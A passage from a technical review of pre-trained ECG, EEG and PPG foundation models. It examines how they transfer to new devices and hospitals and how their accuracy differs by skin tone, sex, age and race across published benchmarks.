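Movement appears to be the main obstacle for heart rate. Models trained on data from hospital finger clips work on green-light watches after researchers refit a probe on their features, and the largest improvements have come from pre-training that makes models robust to noise. Differences between wearers also matter, if the reported gains from personal data are even roughly right.

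For stress, the labels are probably a bigger problem than an unfamiliar sensor or noise. Probes on the frozen Pulse-PPG model recognised stress with an AUROC of 0.97 in a laboratory, where researchers knew when they had put participants under stress, but only 0.57 in daily life. Fine-tuning raised the daily-life figure only to 0.59. The daily-life labels came from people answering prompts on their phones, often after the moment had passed, and the researchers counted "unsure" as stressed. Everyday stress may also be milder than laboratory stress. An unfamiliar sensor can't explain the poor daily-life result, because the recordings came from the same watch study as the pre-training data. Noise alone is also an unlikely explanation, because the same embeddings could be used to detect whether the wearer was moving with an AUROC of 0.87.

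Predictions of blood pressure and blood chemistry have a more basic limit, because a short pulse wave seems to contain little information about either. Better labels or a familiar sensor can't fix that, and pre-training on patients from the same hospital doesn't seem to help much either. After fine-tuning, the small PPG models' errors were typically 1.2% lower than the general models' on data from the hospital that supplied the PPG models' pre-training data, and 1.1% lower on other large datasets.

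The effect of changing the sensor is the least certain, because refitting a probe hides much of it. A direct test would have the same people wear a finger clip and a watch while using a phone camera, then apply a predictor fitted to one device's data to data from the other two, without refitting it. The people, their movements and the reference measurements would be the same, so any loss of accuracy would come from the device and its position on the body.

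## Transfer of ECG and EEG models to new hospitals and recording equipment

ECG and EEG electrodes measure voltages, so skin pigment can't absorb part of the signal as it does in PPG. If an ECG model is less accurate for one racial group than another, the cause must be something else, such as different illnesses, different hospital equipment or too few similar patients in the training data. Illness and equipment also vary between hospitals, so a model can lose accuracy at a new hospital even if the racial mix of patients is the same.

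### What changes in an electrical signal

Each ECG lead is a difference between voltages. With electrodes on the left arm (LA), right arm (RA) and left leg (LL), the first three leads are

$$\text{I} = \text{LA} - \text{RA}, \qquad \text{II} = \text{LL} - \text{RA}, \qquad \text{III} = \text{LL} - \text{LA}.$$

If a technician swaps the two arm electrodes, lead I turns upside down and leads II and III trade places, although the heartbeat is unchanged. Chest electrodes a few centimetres out of place also change the shape of the trace.

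Most 12-lead models need all 12 leads as input, so when a portable device records only one or two, software fills in the rest with zeros. Coppola and colleagues built a model, RELAY, that accepts whatever leads are present. Its AUROC fell by about 0.06 when they gave it zeros for the absent leads instead. Other models require a label for each lead, but the signal from an adhesive patch may match none of the standard 12. The AUROC of one such model, ST-MEM, ranged from 0.50 to 0.82 on the same patch recordings, depending on which lead the researchers labeled them as.

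ECG machines also differ in the filters they use to remove slow drift and mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Europe and China and 60 Hz in the United States. A filter that removes too much slow variation can distort the part of the trace that doctors check for signs of a heart attack.

Hospitals also label the same findings differently. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of frozen ECG models on data from Germany, Brazil, the United States and China, tests whether their embeddings reveal a "conduction disturbance". That category covers ten diagnoses in the German data but three in the Brazilian. Every model scored higher on the Brazilian data, probably partly because the category is narrower there.

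The share of a model's alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is. If a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, half of its alarms are correct where 10% of patients have the disease, but only 8% are correct where 1% have it. Average age also varies, from about 52 in a Shanghai hospital to 65 among British volunteers across the six datasets used in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025).

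### Tests of three ECG models on outside data

ECGFounder has some of the best evidence from tests of unchanged models. In *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) describe training it on the American Harvard-Emory database to recognise 150 findings that specialists had recorded. Its pre-training was therefore supervised, unlike that of most foundation models.

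On ECGs from 827 Brazilian patients, the model recognised six common abnormalities with an average AUROC of 0.981. A network trained on two million ECGs from the same source scored 0.980. This is a strong result for a model trained elsewhere, but some of the six conditions had very few cases, including 13 of atrial fibrillation.

On PTB-XL, a German collection of about 21,800 ECGs, the average was 0.924, with large differences between diagnoses:

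| Finding in PTB-XL | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,514 | 0.993 |
| Left bundle branch block | 539 | 0.989 |
| Anteroseptal heart attack | 2,415 | 0.945 |
| Anterolateral heart attack | 297 | 0.945 |
| Anterior heart attack | 360 | 0.635 |
| Unusually small main spikes (low voltage) | 182 | 0.581 |

The model did poorly on anterior heart attacks but well on the two neighbouring categories, so it can probably recognise damage to the front of the heart. The American and German specialists may have drawn the boundaries between these categories differently. Rescaling probably explains the low-voltage result. Li and colleagues rescaled every signal by its own standard deviation before giving it to the model, which removes the absolute height of the spikes. Retraining on German patients wouldn't restore that information unless the researchers also changed the rescaling.

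Li and colleagues also built a single-lead version of ECGFounder and tested it on a public collection of recordings from a handheld AliveCor device. It scored 0.975 for normal rhythm and 0.957 for atrial fibrillation. Coppola and colleagues tested ECGFounder on the same collection and got only 0.83 and 0.78. They used the 12-lead version, fine-tuned it on PTB-XL and filled the 11 missing leads with zeros. The handheld device therefore can't explain most of the loss, which probably comes from how each team prepared the model for a single lead. One member of Li's team holds significant stock in AliveCor.

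McKeen, Masood and colleagues (2025) in Toronto pre-trained ECG-FM on public ECGs from the United States, Germany and China, keeping their own hospitals' 622,000 recordings out of pre-training. They then fine-tuned it on labelled Toronto recordings and tested it on other Toronto patients from a different period. It achieved an AUROC of 0.929 for identifying hearts that pump out 40% or less of their blood with each beat.

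CSFM, an Oxford-led model by Gu and colleagues, takes a wider range of inputs. They trained it on recordings from 1.7 million people, about 90% of them Brazilian, then fine-tuned it separately on each dataset and compared it with networks trained from scratch. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the diagnoses.

| Input and dataset | Best CSFM | Best network from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld single-lead ECG, CinC17 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
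| 12-lead ECG, PTB-XL | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| PPG, SimBand | 0.40 | 0.36 |

CSFM scored higher in all three comparisons, but the 95% intervals overlap in each. The gain was clearer for detecting false alarms in American intensive-care units, where CSFM used one ECG lead and PPG. Its AUROC was 0.967, against 0.931 for the best network trained from scratch. In another experiment, the team trained models on 12-lead PTB-XL recordings, then adapted them to six, two or one lead. With a tenth of the labelled data, CSFM did about as well as conventional networks with all of it. None of these experiments tested a finished CSFM predictor on equipment from which it had no labelled data.

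*Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation* reports one of the largest external tests of ECG models, covering 821,403 recordings from ten outside datasets. The AUROC of its two models, DeepECG-SL and DeepECG-SSL, fell by only 0.02 to 0.05. Together with the ECGFounder results, this suggests that models transfer fairly well between hospitals when they detect common abnormalities from a full 12-lead ECG. The average AUROC of seven published models fell more, by 0.12 to 0.35, when Coppola and colleagues cut 12-lead recordings down to one or two leads.

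There is less evidence on how well models predict outcomes at new hospitals. Outcomes depend on treatment and local practice as well as the heart. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025) includes a relevant test, in which researchers fine-tune a model to predict death in Brazilian patients and evaluate it on American patients.

### When pre-training beats training from scratch

A foundation model's accuracy at a new hospital is more informative when compared with that of a small network trained there from scratch. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, made this comparison for eight foundation models on 26 tasks. They fine-tuned each model on labelled data from each dataset, except for a few tasks where they reused a model trained on related labels. They acknowledge that they did not test the models on data from a different source than the labelled training data.

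The table gives AUROCs for some of the tasks. ECG-CPC is a small foundation model that Al-Masud and colleagues developed themselves. S4 and Net1D are networks trained from scratch.

| Task | ECGFounder | ECG-FM | ECG-CPC | S4 | Net1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, PTB-XL (Germany) | 0.934 | 0.927 | 0.949 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Diagnoses, Georgia (US) | 0.920 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.884 |
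| Diagnoses, CODE-15% (Brazil) | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| Diagnoses in children, ZZU pECG (China) | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.868 |
| Ultrasound findings, EchoNext | 0.817 | 0.772 | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| Non-cardiac diagnoses, MIMIC-IV-ECG (US) | 0.701 | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.714 | 0.672 |

ECGFounder uses the Net1D design, so the difference between those two columns is a fair measure of what pre-training added, which was between 0.004 and 0.036 on these tasks. But S4, without any pre-training and with only 2.2 million parameters to ECGFounder's 33.8 million, did better on four of the six tasks. A hospital with plenty of labelled ECGs could gain as much from choosing a better network as from downloading a pre-trained one.

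Pre-training helps more when labels are scarce. Al-Masud and colleagues measured this on EchoNext by training on progressively smaller subsets and fitting the curve

$$1 - \text{AUROC} = C N^{-\alpha} + L_0,$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled recordings, $\alpha$ is how fast the error shrinks and $L_0$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They then calculated how many labels each foundation model needed to match S4 trained on 250 to 1,000 recordings. ECGFounder needed 30% to 62% as many, ECG-CPC 21% to 40%, and a model called ECG-JEPA 11% to 42%. The paper's abstract summarises this as a 3.3- to 9-fold saving, but those are best cases. At the other end of each range, the saving is only 1.6- to 2.5-fold. ECG-JEPA learned fastest from a few hundred recordings, while ECG-CPC reached higher accuracy with more than about 1,000.

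McKeen and colleagues found a similar pattern with much larger labelled sets. ECG-FM beat two networks trained from scratch when all three had about 100,000 labelled recordings, but on ordinary ECG reading the scores converged as the labelled set grew. On the heart's pumping strength, ECG-FM stayed ahead at every size they tried. In the DeepECG comparison, which also fits this pattern, the self-supervised model did better on tasks with few labels, such as detecting an inherited rhythm disorder, while a supervised model 60 times smaller matched it on ordinary diagnoses.

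Larger models aren't reliably better. *PACE-ECG* (2026) predicts death and heart failure after a heart attack with a network about 41 times smaller than DeepECG-SSL, yet it did better than DeepECG-SSL on both data like its own and external data. It was trained to match ECGs taken close together in time from the same patient, which may suit those two outcomes particularly well.

The two ECG benchmarks tested different models named ECG-JEPA, one by Kim and one by Weimann and Conrad. One was among the best models in its benchmark, and the other was among the worst in *Looking Beyond Accuracy*. ECGFounder did well in both benchmarks. A simple classifier using its embeddings recognised conduction disturbances in the German data with an F1 of 0.81 when trained on fewer than 500 recordings and 0.87 when trained on more than 5,000. ECG-FM came a close second, but three of the four test collections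 overlap with its pre-training data.

### Children and other under-studied patients

Tests on children are scarce, but the benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues includes one on about 12,000 Chinese ECGs. Children's hearts beat faster than adults' and their normal traces look different, and the models had no pre-training data from children. After fine-tuning, Kim's ECG-JEPA reached an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.897 for S4. The other foundation models matched S4 or did worse. This shows that adult pre-training can help when a children's hospital has thousands of labelled ECGs, but not that a model made for adults is safe to use on a child without retraining.

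Tests outside the United States, Europe and China are scarce too. Most use Brazilian ECGs from a single telehealth network in the state of Minas Gerais. ECG-FM was also tested on Canadian ECGs, and Gu and colleagues tested CSFM on surgical patients in South Korea. None of the named test sets for ECGFounder, ECG-FM and CSFM, or in the two benchmarks, come from Africa or South Asia. Li and colleagues list ECGFounder's mostly American training data among its limitations. The Brazilian result is reassuring about six common abnormalities, but it provides little evidence about performance on illnesses that are rare in the United States and common elsewhere.

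### EEG models and unfamiliar brains

EEG models are harder to transfer than ECG models because EEG recordings differ more between people and laboratories. Scalp voltages are only millionths of a volt, and they reach the electrodes through a skull whose thickness varies. The folds of the brain also differ, so the same activity can point towards one electrode in one person and a neighbouring electrode in another. Thick hair can prevent good contact between the electrodes and the scalp. The number of electrodes also varies, and may range from a handful in a sleep recording to more than 60 in a laboratory cap.

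The choice of reference also changes the recorded EEG signal. Suppose one electrode is 12 microvolts above a reference at the ear and its neighbour is 10 microvolts above the same reference. A laboratory that measures from the ear records 12 microvolts at the first electrode, while one that uses a bipolar montage, which subtracts neighbouring electrodes from each other, records 2. A network trained on ear-referenced recordings would then receive a signal one-sixth the size it would have been with the ear reference.

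*OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) tests EEG foundation models mainly on people whose recordings weren't in the labelled training data. With full fine-tuning, nine of the foundation models ranked above the specialist network EEGNet, and seven ranked above EEGConformer, another specialist network. When the foundation models were frozen and only a probe was trained on their embeddings, only five ranked above EEGConformer. Many EEG embeddings therefore aren't good enough to use without fine-tuning, even on familiar equipment. The benchmark ranks models by their average position across tasks, so the rankings don't show whether the margins are large enough to matter.

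*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes EEG-Arena, the broadest comparison. It compares 30 foundation models with 25 supervised models on 57 tasks from 23 datasets, and excludes results where a model's pre-training data overlaps with the test dataset. Foundation models beat strong specialist networks on most tasks, though their advantage was less consistent with bipolar recordings. Models that accept any set of electrodes outperformed fixed-layout models on most of the electrode layouts tested. Larger models were not consistently more accurate.

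EEG-Arena also compared pre-trained models with the same networks trained from scratch. Pre-training helped more, and more consistently, as the amount of labelled data grew, whereas in ECG it usually helps most when labelled data are scarce. This is possibly because EEG datasets are small, so even the larger ones may be well below the size at which training from scratch matches pre-training. A few labelled recordings may also be too few to adapt a model to a new task and electrode layout. If so, a small clinic would benefit less from EEG pre-training than the ECG results suggest.

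Both EEG benchmarks mostly train and test on different people from the same dataset. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) also tests its five frozen models on outside cohorts. One of its four main datasets, CAUEEG, can't be divided by patient in the main test, so the researchers divided it by recording and ran a separate check on a subset with no patient overlap.

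### Whether more varied training data helps

Many developers argue that models need pre-training data from many hospitals and countries to transfer well. *OpenECG* (2025) pools 1.2 million public ECGs for this reason. The results of the best experiment on this question are more complicated.

Khattak and colleagues pre-trained the same kind of ECG network on collections from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai, separately and together. They then used the embeddings to predict age and sex, which every collection records. When they trained and tested each predictor within a single collection, the combined model did best, with an average age error of 7.9 years against 8.2 for the best single-source model. But the combined model was also pre-trained on more data, 5.2 million ECGs compared with 1.1 to 1.6 million for each single-source model.

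Khattak and colleagues trained predictors on the combined model's embeddings of Boston patients and applied them unchanged to patients in Brazil and Shanghai. The predictors failed badly, as the first row below shows.

| How pre-training grouped the ECGs | Age error, Brazil (years) | Sex AUROC, Brazil | Age error, Shanghai (years) | Sex AUROC, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources mixed in each batch | 24.0 | 0.60 | 14.5 | 0.65 |
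| One source per batch | 7.9 | 0.93 | 7.2 | 0.94 |

An error of 24 years is worse than giving everyone the average age, which produces an error of about 14 years if ages have a standard deviation of 17. The model failed even though its pre-training had included unlabelled ECGs from both places.

The cause seems to be the contrastive training, which pushed apart ECGs from different people in the same batch. When a batch mixes four sources, differences in recording equipment are enough to separate many of the ECGs, so training rewards the network for encoding the equipment. Plots of the embeddings showed a separate cluster for each source, and the clusters matched the type of recorder more closely than patients' ethnicity. When Khattak and colleagues filled each batch from a single source, equipment became less useful for telling ECGs apart. The clusters disappeared and most of the accuracy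 returned, as the second row shows.

Other models' embeddings also reflect where a recording came from. In *Looking Beyond Accuracy*, an ECG's nearest neighbours in the embedding space of Weimann and Conrad's model always came from the same dataset, but often had a different diagnosis.

Khattak and colleagues' repair shows that varied data can support good transfer, but not that variety causes it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to pre-train one network on, say, a million ECGs from one hospital and another on a million from ten, with the same number of patients, and test both unchanged at an eleventh. None of these studies did this. The nearest comparison is between the Boston and Brazilian single-source models, which were trained on almost equal numbers of ECGs (1.11 and 1.12 million). The Boston model did slightly better, with an age error of 8.2 years against 8.4. Its patients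 were sicker, which may have given it a wider range of heart signals, but the datasets also differed in the number of ECGs per patient, with about nine in Boston and fewer than three in Brazil.

*Sensing Cardiac Health Across Scenarios and Devices* (2025), the preprint on CSFM, compares pre-training on all its sources with pre-training on one American collection. The full mixture usually did better, but it was also much larger. In the same experiment, a model trained on a single lead from every source did worse than one trained on 12-lead ECGs and text reports from the American collection alone, even when the test used only one lead. Richer recordings can therefore matter more than additional hospitals.

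The evidence that more pre-training data helps is stronger. In *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026) found that most of the five training methods they tested kept improving as the data grew to 11 million samples, although the choice of network seemed to matter more. EEG-Arena also found steady gains from more pre-training data when the network was held fixed.

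## Accuracy of pre-trained models by skin tone, sex, age and race

Researchers who have audited pre-trained models report mostly small differences in accuracy by sex, mixed results by race and very little about skin tone. The largest gaps tend to appear in the smallest groups, so it is often unclear whether they are real.

### PaPaGei and skin tone

Pillai and colleagues tested PaPaGei on finger recordings from 231 people from Europe and sub-Saharan Africa in the Vital Videos dataset. Most had Fitzpatrick type V or VI skin. The team trained probes on data from 60% of the people, estimated blood pressure in the other 40% (about 92 people), and compared eight methods separately for skin types I to III and IV to VI.

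PaPaGei's main version had the lowest errors in the lighter-skinned group. In the darker-skinned group, two other pre-trained models did better, one on systolic pressure and the other on diastolic. Pillai and colleagues conclude that PaPaGei needs more work on darker skin. But a model can be less accurate than others on darker skin and still be as accurate there as on lighter skin, so showing a gap would require comparing PaPaGei's own errors between the two groups.

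The test is also too small to show much. PaPaGei's average systolic error over everyone was 14.7 mmHg, with a 95% interval from 12.5 to 16.8. If a quarter of the 92 people had lighter skin, the interval for the difference in error between the two groups would extend about 5 mmHg either way, a third of the average error. Pillai and colleagues pre-trained the model five times and picked the best run for each task, which could easily change the ranking of methods in groups this small. If most of the lighter-skinned participants were European and most of the darker-skinned ones African, any difference could come from the recording sites rather than skin tone.

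### Apple's models by ethnicity, sex and age

In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) describe an Apple model that learns from behaviour instead of pulse waves. It takes in a week of hourly values for 27 measures, including steps, walking speed and resting heart rate. They fitted probes to its frozen embeddings and to those of Apple's earlier PPG model, and tested both on other participants in the same American study. Of the 161,855 people in the behavioural model's pre-training cohort, 36% were female, 79% White, 11% Hispanic, 7% Asian and 6% Black. Participants could choose more than one ethnicity.

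Each cell below gives the AUROC of the PPG model, then that of the behavioural model.

| Task | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.73 |
| Taking calcium-channel blockers | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Smoking | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
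| Pregnancy | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.57 | 0.79 / 0.72 |

The PPG model may well be bad at detecting pregnancy in Black women, but this test can't establish that. The model scored 0.53 for Black participants, barely better than guessing, and the published 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.60 is far below the White figure. However, the test counts weeks rather than women, and only about 49 of the 9,897 weeks from Black participants were positive. One pregnancy can supply about 43 positive weeks, so those 49 could come from as few as two pregnancies. The interval is about as wide as 49 independent observations would give, so it almost certainly overstates the precision.

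The heart-failure figures have a similar problem. Only 18 of the 1,483 Black participants had heart failure, and the PPG model's interval for Black participants (0.70 to 0.92) includes its result for White participants. The gap in respiratory infections is harder to dismiss because it appears in both models and is based on nearly 300 positive weeks from Black participants, though these may come from only about 60 infections.

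The PPG model recognised heart failure about equally well in men (AUROC 0.89) and women (0.88). When the two models' embeddings were combined, smoking was easier to detect in women (0.86, against 0.78 in men) and infections in men (0.78, against 0.73 in women). Accuracy was not consistently lower for either sex, although men made up most of the pre-training cohort. The PPG model's AUROC for heart failure was 0.75 in people aged 33 or younger and 0.89 in those over 47. The younger group had only about 29 cases, but the intervals for the two age groups don't overlap.

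### OpenMHC by age and sex

*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) partly substitutes for Apple's unreleased models and data. It provides phone and watch data from 11,894 people, along with the team's own versions of Apple's behavioural model and of LSM-2, a Google model that learns by filling in missing sensor data. These models use summaries such as step counts and heart rate rather than raw pulse waves.

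The prediction test covers 32 outcomes, including diagnoses, blood values and mood, in 1,762 people. Of these, 343 were women, 1,331 were men, and the rest did not report their sex. Each model's score is the percentage by which it reduces the error of a simple linear model. LSM-2 reduced the error by 16.5% overall, and by at least 14.8% in each of four groups: women, men, people under 40, and people 40 or over. The LSM-2 team's version of Apple's model reduced it by 2.3% in women and 4.7% in men, but the interval for women runs from about −2.5% to 6.8%.

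These scores measure improvement over the linear model, whose error can differ between groups, so they don't measure the performance gap between groups. Suppose the linear model's error is 0.80 in women and 0.60 in men, and a better model lowers these to 0.68 and 0.54. The better model scores 15% in women and 10% in men but is still less accurate in women. The scores for Apple's model are even harder to interpret. It needs a week of fairly complete data, which Schuetz and colleagues didn't have for 62.7% of the test predictions, so they used the linear model's predictions instead.

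They didn't compare ethnic groups, because only 3,769 participants had reported their ethnicity.

### Racial gaps in predicting heart failure

Researchers examined ECG networks for racial gaps before foundation models became common. The review *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* describes a study of almost 100,000 patients by Noseworthy and colleagues, in which a network recognised weak hearts well in every racial group. It also describes a heart-failure model that was less accurate in young Black women, probably from the work of Kaur and colleagues (2023), who studied disparities by race, sex and age in such models. In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) examined ECG foundation models by age and sex.

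In *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, Patel, An and Chen (2026) also examined race. They followed 187,694 patients from the Harvard-Emory database who had high blood pressure, a past heart attack or both. Over a median of about two and a half years, 20,029 developed heart failure, including 10% of the White patients, 16% of the Black patients and 7% of the Asian patients. They compared the pre-trained ECG-FM with a conventional network, ResNet, and with a copy of ECG-FM trained from random weights.

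| Model | Training on the heart-failure data | C-index | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Whole network | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| ECG-FM, pre-trained | Only a small predictor on top | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| ECG-FM, random start | Whole network | 0.789 | 0.055 |

ResNet was more accurate in all three racial groups, so no group benefits from what Patel and colleagues call a trade-off between accuracy and equity.

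Black patients would lose the most accuracy if a hospital switched from ResNet to pre-trained ECG-FM for its smaller gap between groups. All three models scored highest in Black patients. ResNet's lowest group score is above ECG-FM's lowest, and its gap is 0.022 wider, so its highest score must be more than 0.022 above ECG-FM's highest. The switch would therefore lower the C-index by more than 0.022 in Black patients, compared with 0.009 overall. This calculation assumes that the gaps come from each group's average score over the test rounds. Because the switch would narrow the gap by lowering accuracy, a hospital should choose ResNet on these results.

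Pre-training may have narrowed the gap, but a difference in how the models were trained could also explain the result. Pre-trained ECG-FM had about half the gap of the copy that started from random weights, at nearly the same overall accuracy. Patel and colleagues froze the pre-trained network and trained only the predictor on top, but adjusted all 90.9 million parameters of the copy to a mostly White set of patients. Freezing alone might keep a network from fitting the majority too closely. Fine-tuning the whole pre-trained network would help separate the two explanations, and they list this as future work.

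They also didn't test whether the differences between the gaps could be due to chance. About 5,600 patients were Asian, and about 400 of them developed heart failure. By a rough calculation, the C-index for this group is uncertain by 0.02 in either direction, which is about the size of the difference between the two models' gaps. The comparison between models is somewhat more precise, because every model was tested on the same patients. Gaps by sex were below 0.009 for all three models.

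### Too few training examples

When a model does worse in a minority group, people usually suspect that it was trained on too few recordings from that group. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*. They pre-trained an ECG model on 983,200 recordings, then trained it separately on labelled recordings from men only, women only, White patients only or non-White patients only to detect a weakly pumping heart. The test set had 4,663 men and 4,300 women. Of these patients, 4,440 were White, 925 Asian and 558 Black.

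Models trained on one sex had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90 in both sexes. Models trained only on White or only on non-White patients reached at least 0.90 in every racial group. On external data from a New York hospital, AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. So, at least for this task, a model doesn't need labelled examples from a group to work reasonably well for that group.

A range of 0.85 to 0.90 allows a gap of 0.05, as large as ResNet's racial gap in heart failure. The restriction also applied only to the labelled recordings, so the network could still have learned about the missing group during pre-training. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a network trained from scratch to show that pre-training produced the result. Several authors on the paper by Hsieh and colleagues work for a company, Carelog.

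In the heart-failure study, too, more cases did not mean higher accuracy. The models did best in Black patients, who supplied about 3,000 cases, compared with about 15,000 from White patients. These figures weigh against Patel and colleagues' suggestion that Black patients' higher rate of heart failure gave the models more to learn from. A shortage of examples is still a plausible explanation for Apple's pregnancy result, since the whole dataset had only 430 pregnancies.

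### Different disease rates and harder cases

Two studies used the same 5,442 test patients from EchoNext, a New York collection of ECGs paired with heart ultrasound scans. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests detection of any moderate or severe structural disease, including faulty valves. *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (Zhou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests detection of hearts that pump out 45% or less of their blood with each beat. Both teams used the pre-trained model ST-MEM to estimate the probabilities of 71 ordinary ECG diagnoses, then trained a simpler model on those probabilities. They compared the simpler model with the Columbia mini model, a network trained directly on the New York data. The table gives the AUROCs.

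| Group | People | Structural disease, ST-MEM | Structural disease, Columbia | Weak pumping, ST-MEM | Weak pumping, Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–59 | 2,124 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| 60–69 | 1,318 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.872 | 0.838 |
| 70–79 | 1,154 | 0.790 | 0.779 | 0.897 | 0.862 |
| 80 and over | 846 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.873 | 0.835 |
| Women | 2,731 | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.899 | 0.869 |
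| Men | 2,711 | 0.829 | 0.813 | 0.869 | 0.831 |

For structural disease, accuracy falls steadily with age, by about 0.07 in both models. Pre-training neither caused nor removed this decline, which also appeared in an older network. The review *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* describes a 2022 study by Elias and colleagues in which the network's AUROC for valve disease was 0.81 in patients aged 18 to 60 and 0.73 in those over 80.

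Accuracy in detecting weak pumping shows no such decline, although the patients and their ECGs are the same. Noisier recordings from older people, or too few older people in the training data, are therefore unlikely explanations, because either should reduce accuracy on both tasks. More likely, structural disease is harder to detect in older people. Many 80-year-olds without serious disease probably have somewhat abnormal ECGs, and "structural disease" covers many conditions that differ in how clearly they show on an ECG. The youngest group also spans four decades, so age alone helps rank the people in it by risk.

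Disease rates also matter, but mainly for measures such as the F1 score, which depends partly on the share of alarms that are correct. Weak pumping was about half as common in women (12.4%) as in men (23.0%), so even with equal error rates, that share would be smaller in women. Consistent with this, the ST-MEM model had a higher AUROC in women than in men but a lower F1 score (0.60 against 0.67), so the F1 scores alone would suggest that it worked less well in women.

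The same confusion may affect the review's summary of the 2022 valve study. The review describes the model as numerically worse in Black patients and gives figures of 4.4% for Black patients and 10% for White patients. But it labels these figures as prevalence, so they may show only that valve disease was less common in the Black patients.

The structural-disease model's AUROC was 0.815 in White patients, 0.824 in Black patients, 0.833 in Hispanic patients and 0.841 in Asian patients. This is reassuring for the first three groups, but there were only 153 Asian patients, and the interval for their AUROC was wide, from 0.78 to 0.90.

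### Worse signals and wrong labels

Apple's two models predict the same labels from different data. The PPG model recognised smoking less well in Asian participants than in White ones (0.72 against 0.80), but the behavioural model did about equally well in both. If Asian participants had often misreported whether they smoked, both models should have done worse for them, so the cause is more likely to lie in the pulse wave or in how the PPG model processes it. Skin pigment is unlikely to be the cause, because the PPG model did as well in Black participants as in White ones. Perhaps the Asian smokers smoked less, which would affect their blood vessels less. The gap could also be due to chance. The PPG results include 23 comparisons of another ethnic group with White participants, and if the model were equally good for both groups in every comparison, at least one gap this large would still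 appear about 12% of the time.

The infection gap can be tested in a similar way. Suppose a share of the weeks that Black participants reported as infected were really ordinary weeks, and only a fraction $f$ were correct. A model's measured AUROC would then be

$$0.5 + f\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

Random label errors could explain the PPG model's fall in AUROC from 0.729 in White participants to 0.637 in Black participants only if $f$ were 0.60. Such errors would shrink every model's margin above 0.5 in the same proportion. Erturk and colleagues also tested a simple baseline that used weekly averages and spreads of the 27 behavioural measures plus age, sex and body mass index. With $f$ at 0.60, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.628 in White participants to 0.577 in Black participants, but it was 0.629. Random label errors therefore don't explain the gap.

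In the same comparison, the pre-trained PPG model improved on the baseline by 0.10 in White participants and by less than 0.01 in Black participants. If larger tests confirm this, the problem is that the embeddings hold less of the useful information about Black people, not that infections are harder to detect in them by any method. The reason is unknown, but skin pigment alone is unlikely to be responsible, since the behavioural model has the same gap and most of its inputs don't come from an optical sensor.

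Labels can also be systematically wrong, which is harder to detect. Suppose two groups each have 100 people with a disease, and doctors have diagnosed 90 in one group and 60 in the other. A model catches 80% of the diagnosed cases but only half of the undiagnosed ones, which look less typical. An audit based on the diagnoses would find a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, when the true figures are 77% and 68%. Labels taken from heart-failure records and self-reported illnesses are open to this problem. EchoNext's labels are less so because every patient had an ultrasound scan, although the data still include only patients whom someone judged to need one.

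### Groups that are hardly tested

Skin tone is the largest gap in the testing of PPG models. The PaPaGei test covers one task, with at most a few dozen people in each lighter-skinned group, and Apple's comparison groups people by ethnicity instead of skin tone. Neither shows whether pre-trained models estimate heart rate less accurately on dark skin during movement, when a weaker optical signal would be most likely to cause errors. OpenMHC records Fitzpatrick skin type in three levels, so researchers could at least compare the accuracy of its behavioural models across skin tones.

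Even very large studies have too few cases in small ethnic groups for firm conclusions. Apple's heart-failure test had about nine cases among American Indian participants and four among Middle Eastern ones. In EchoNext, about 25 Asian patients had a weakly pumping heart. Groups defined by several traits are smaller still, and most of these results list race, sex and age separately, so they would not show a problem like the one in young Black women. The Apple and EchoNext data come only from American adults.

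Most of the audits also report only how well a model ranks people. As the oximeter example showed, a constant shift in one group's scores can triple that group's missed cases while leaving AUROC unchanged. Before setting an alarm threshold, a hospital would need to know each group's missed cases and false alarms at that threshold, estimated from enough patients with the disease.

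## Methods for narrowing the gaps

The remedy for a performance gap depends on its cause. The model may have learned a rule that suits the majority, or learned from too few people in a small group. The sensor may also have recorded a worse signal from some people, which no change to the training can repair.

### Changing the training

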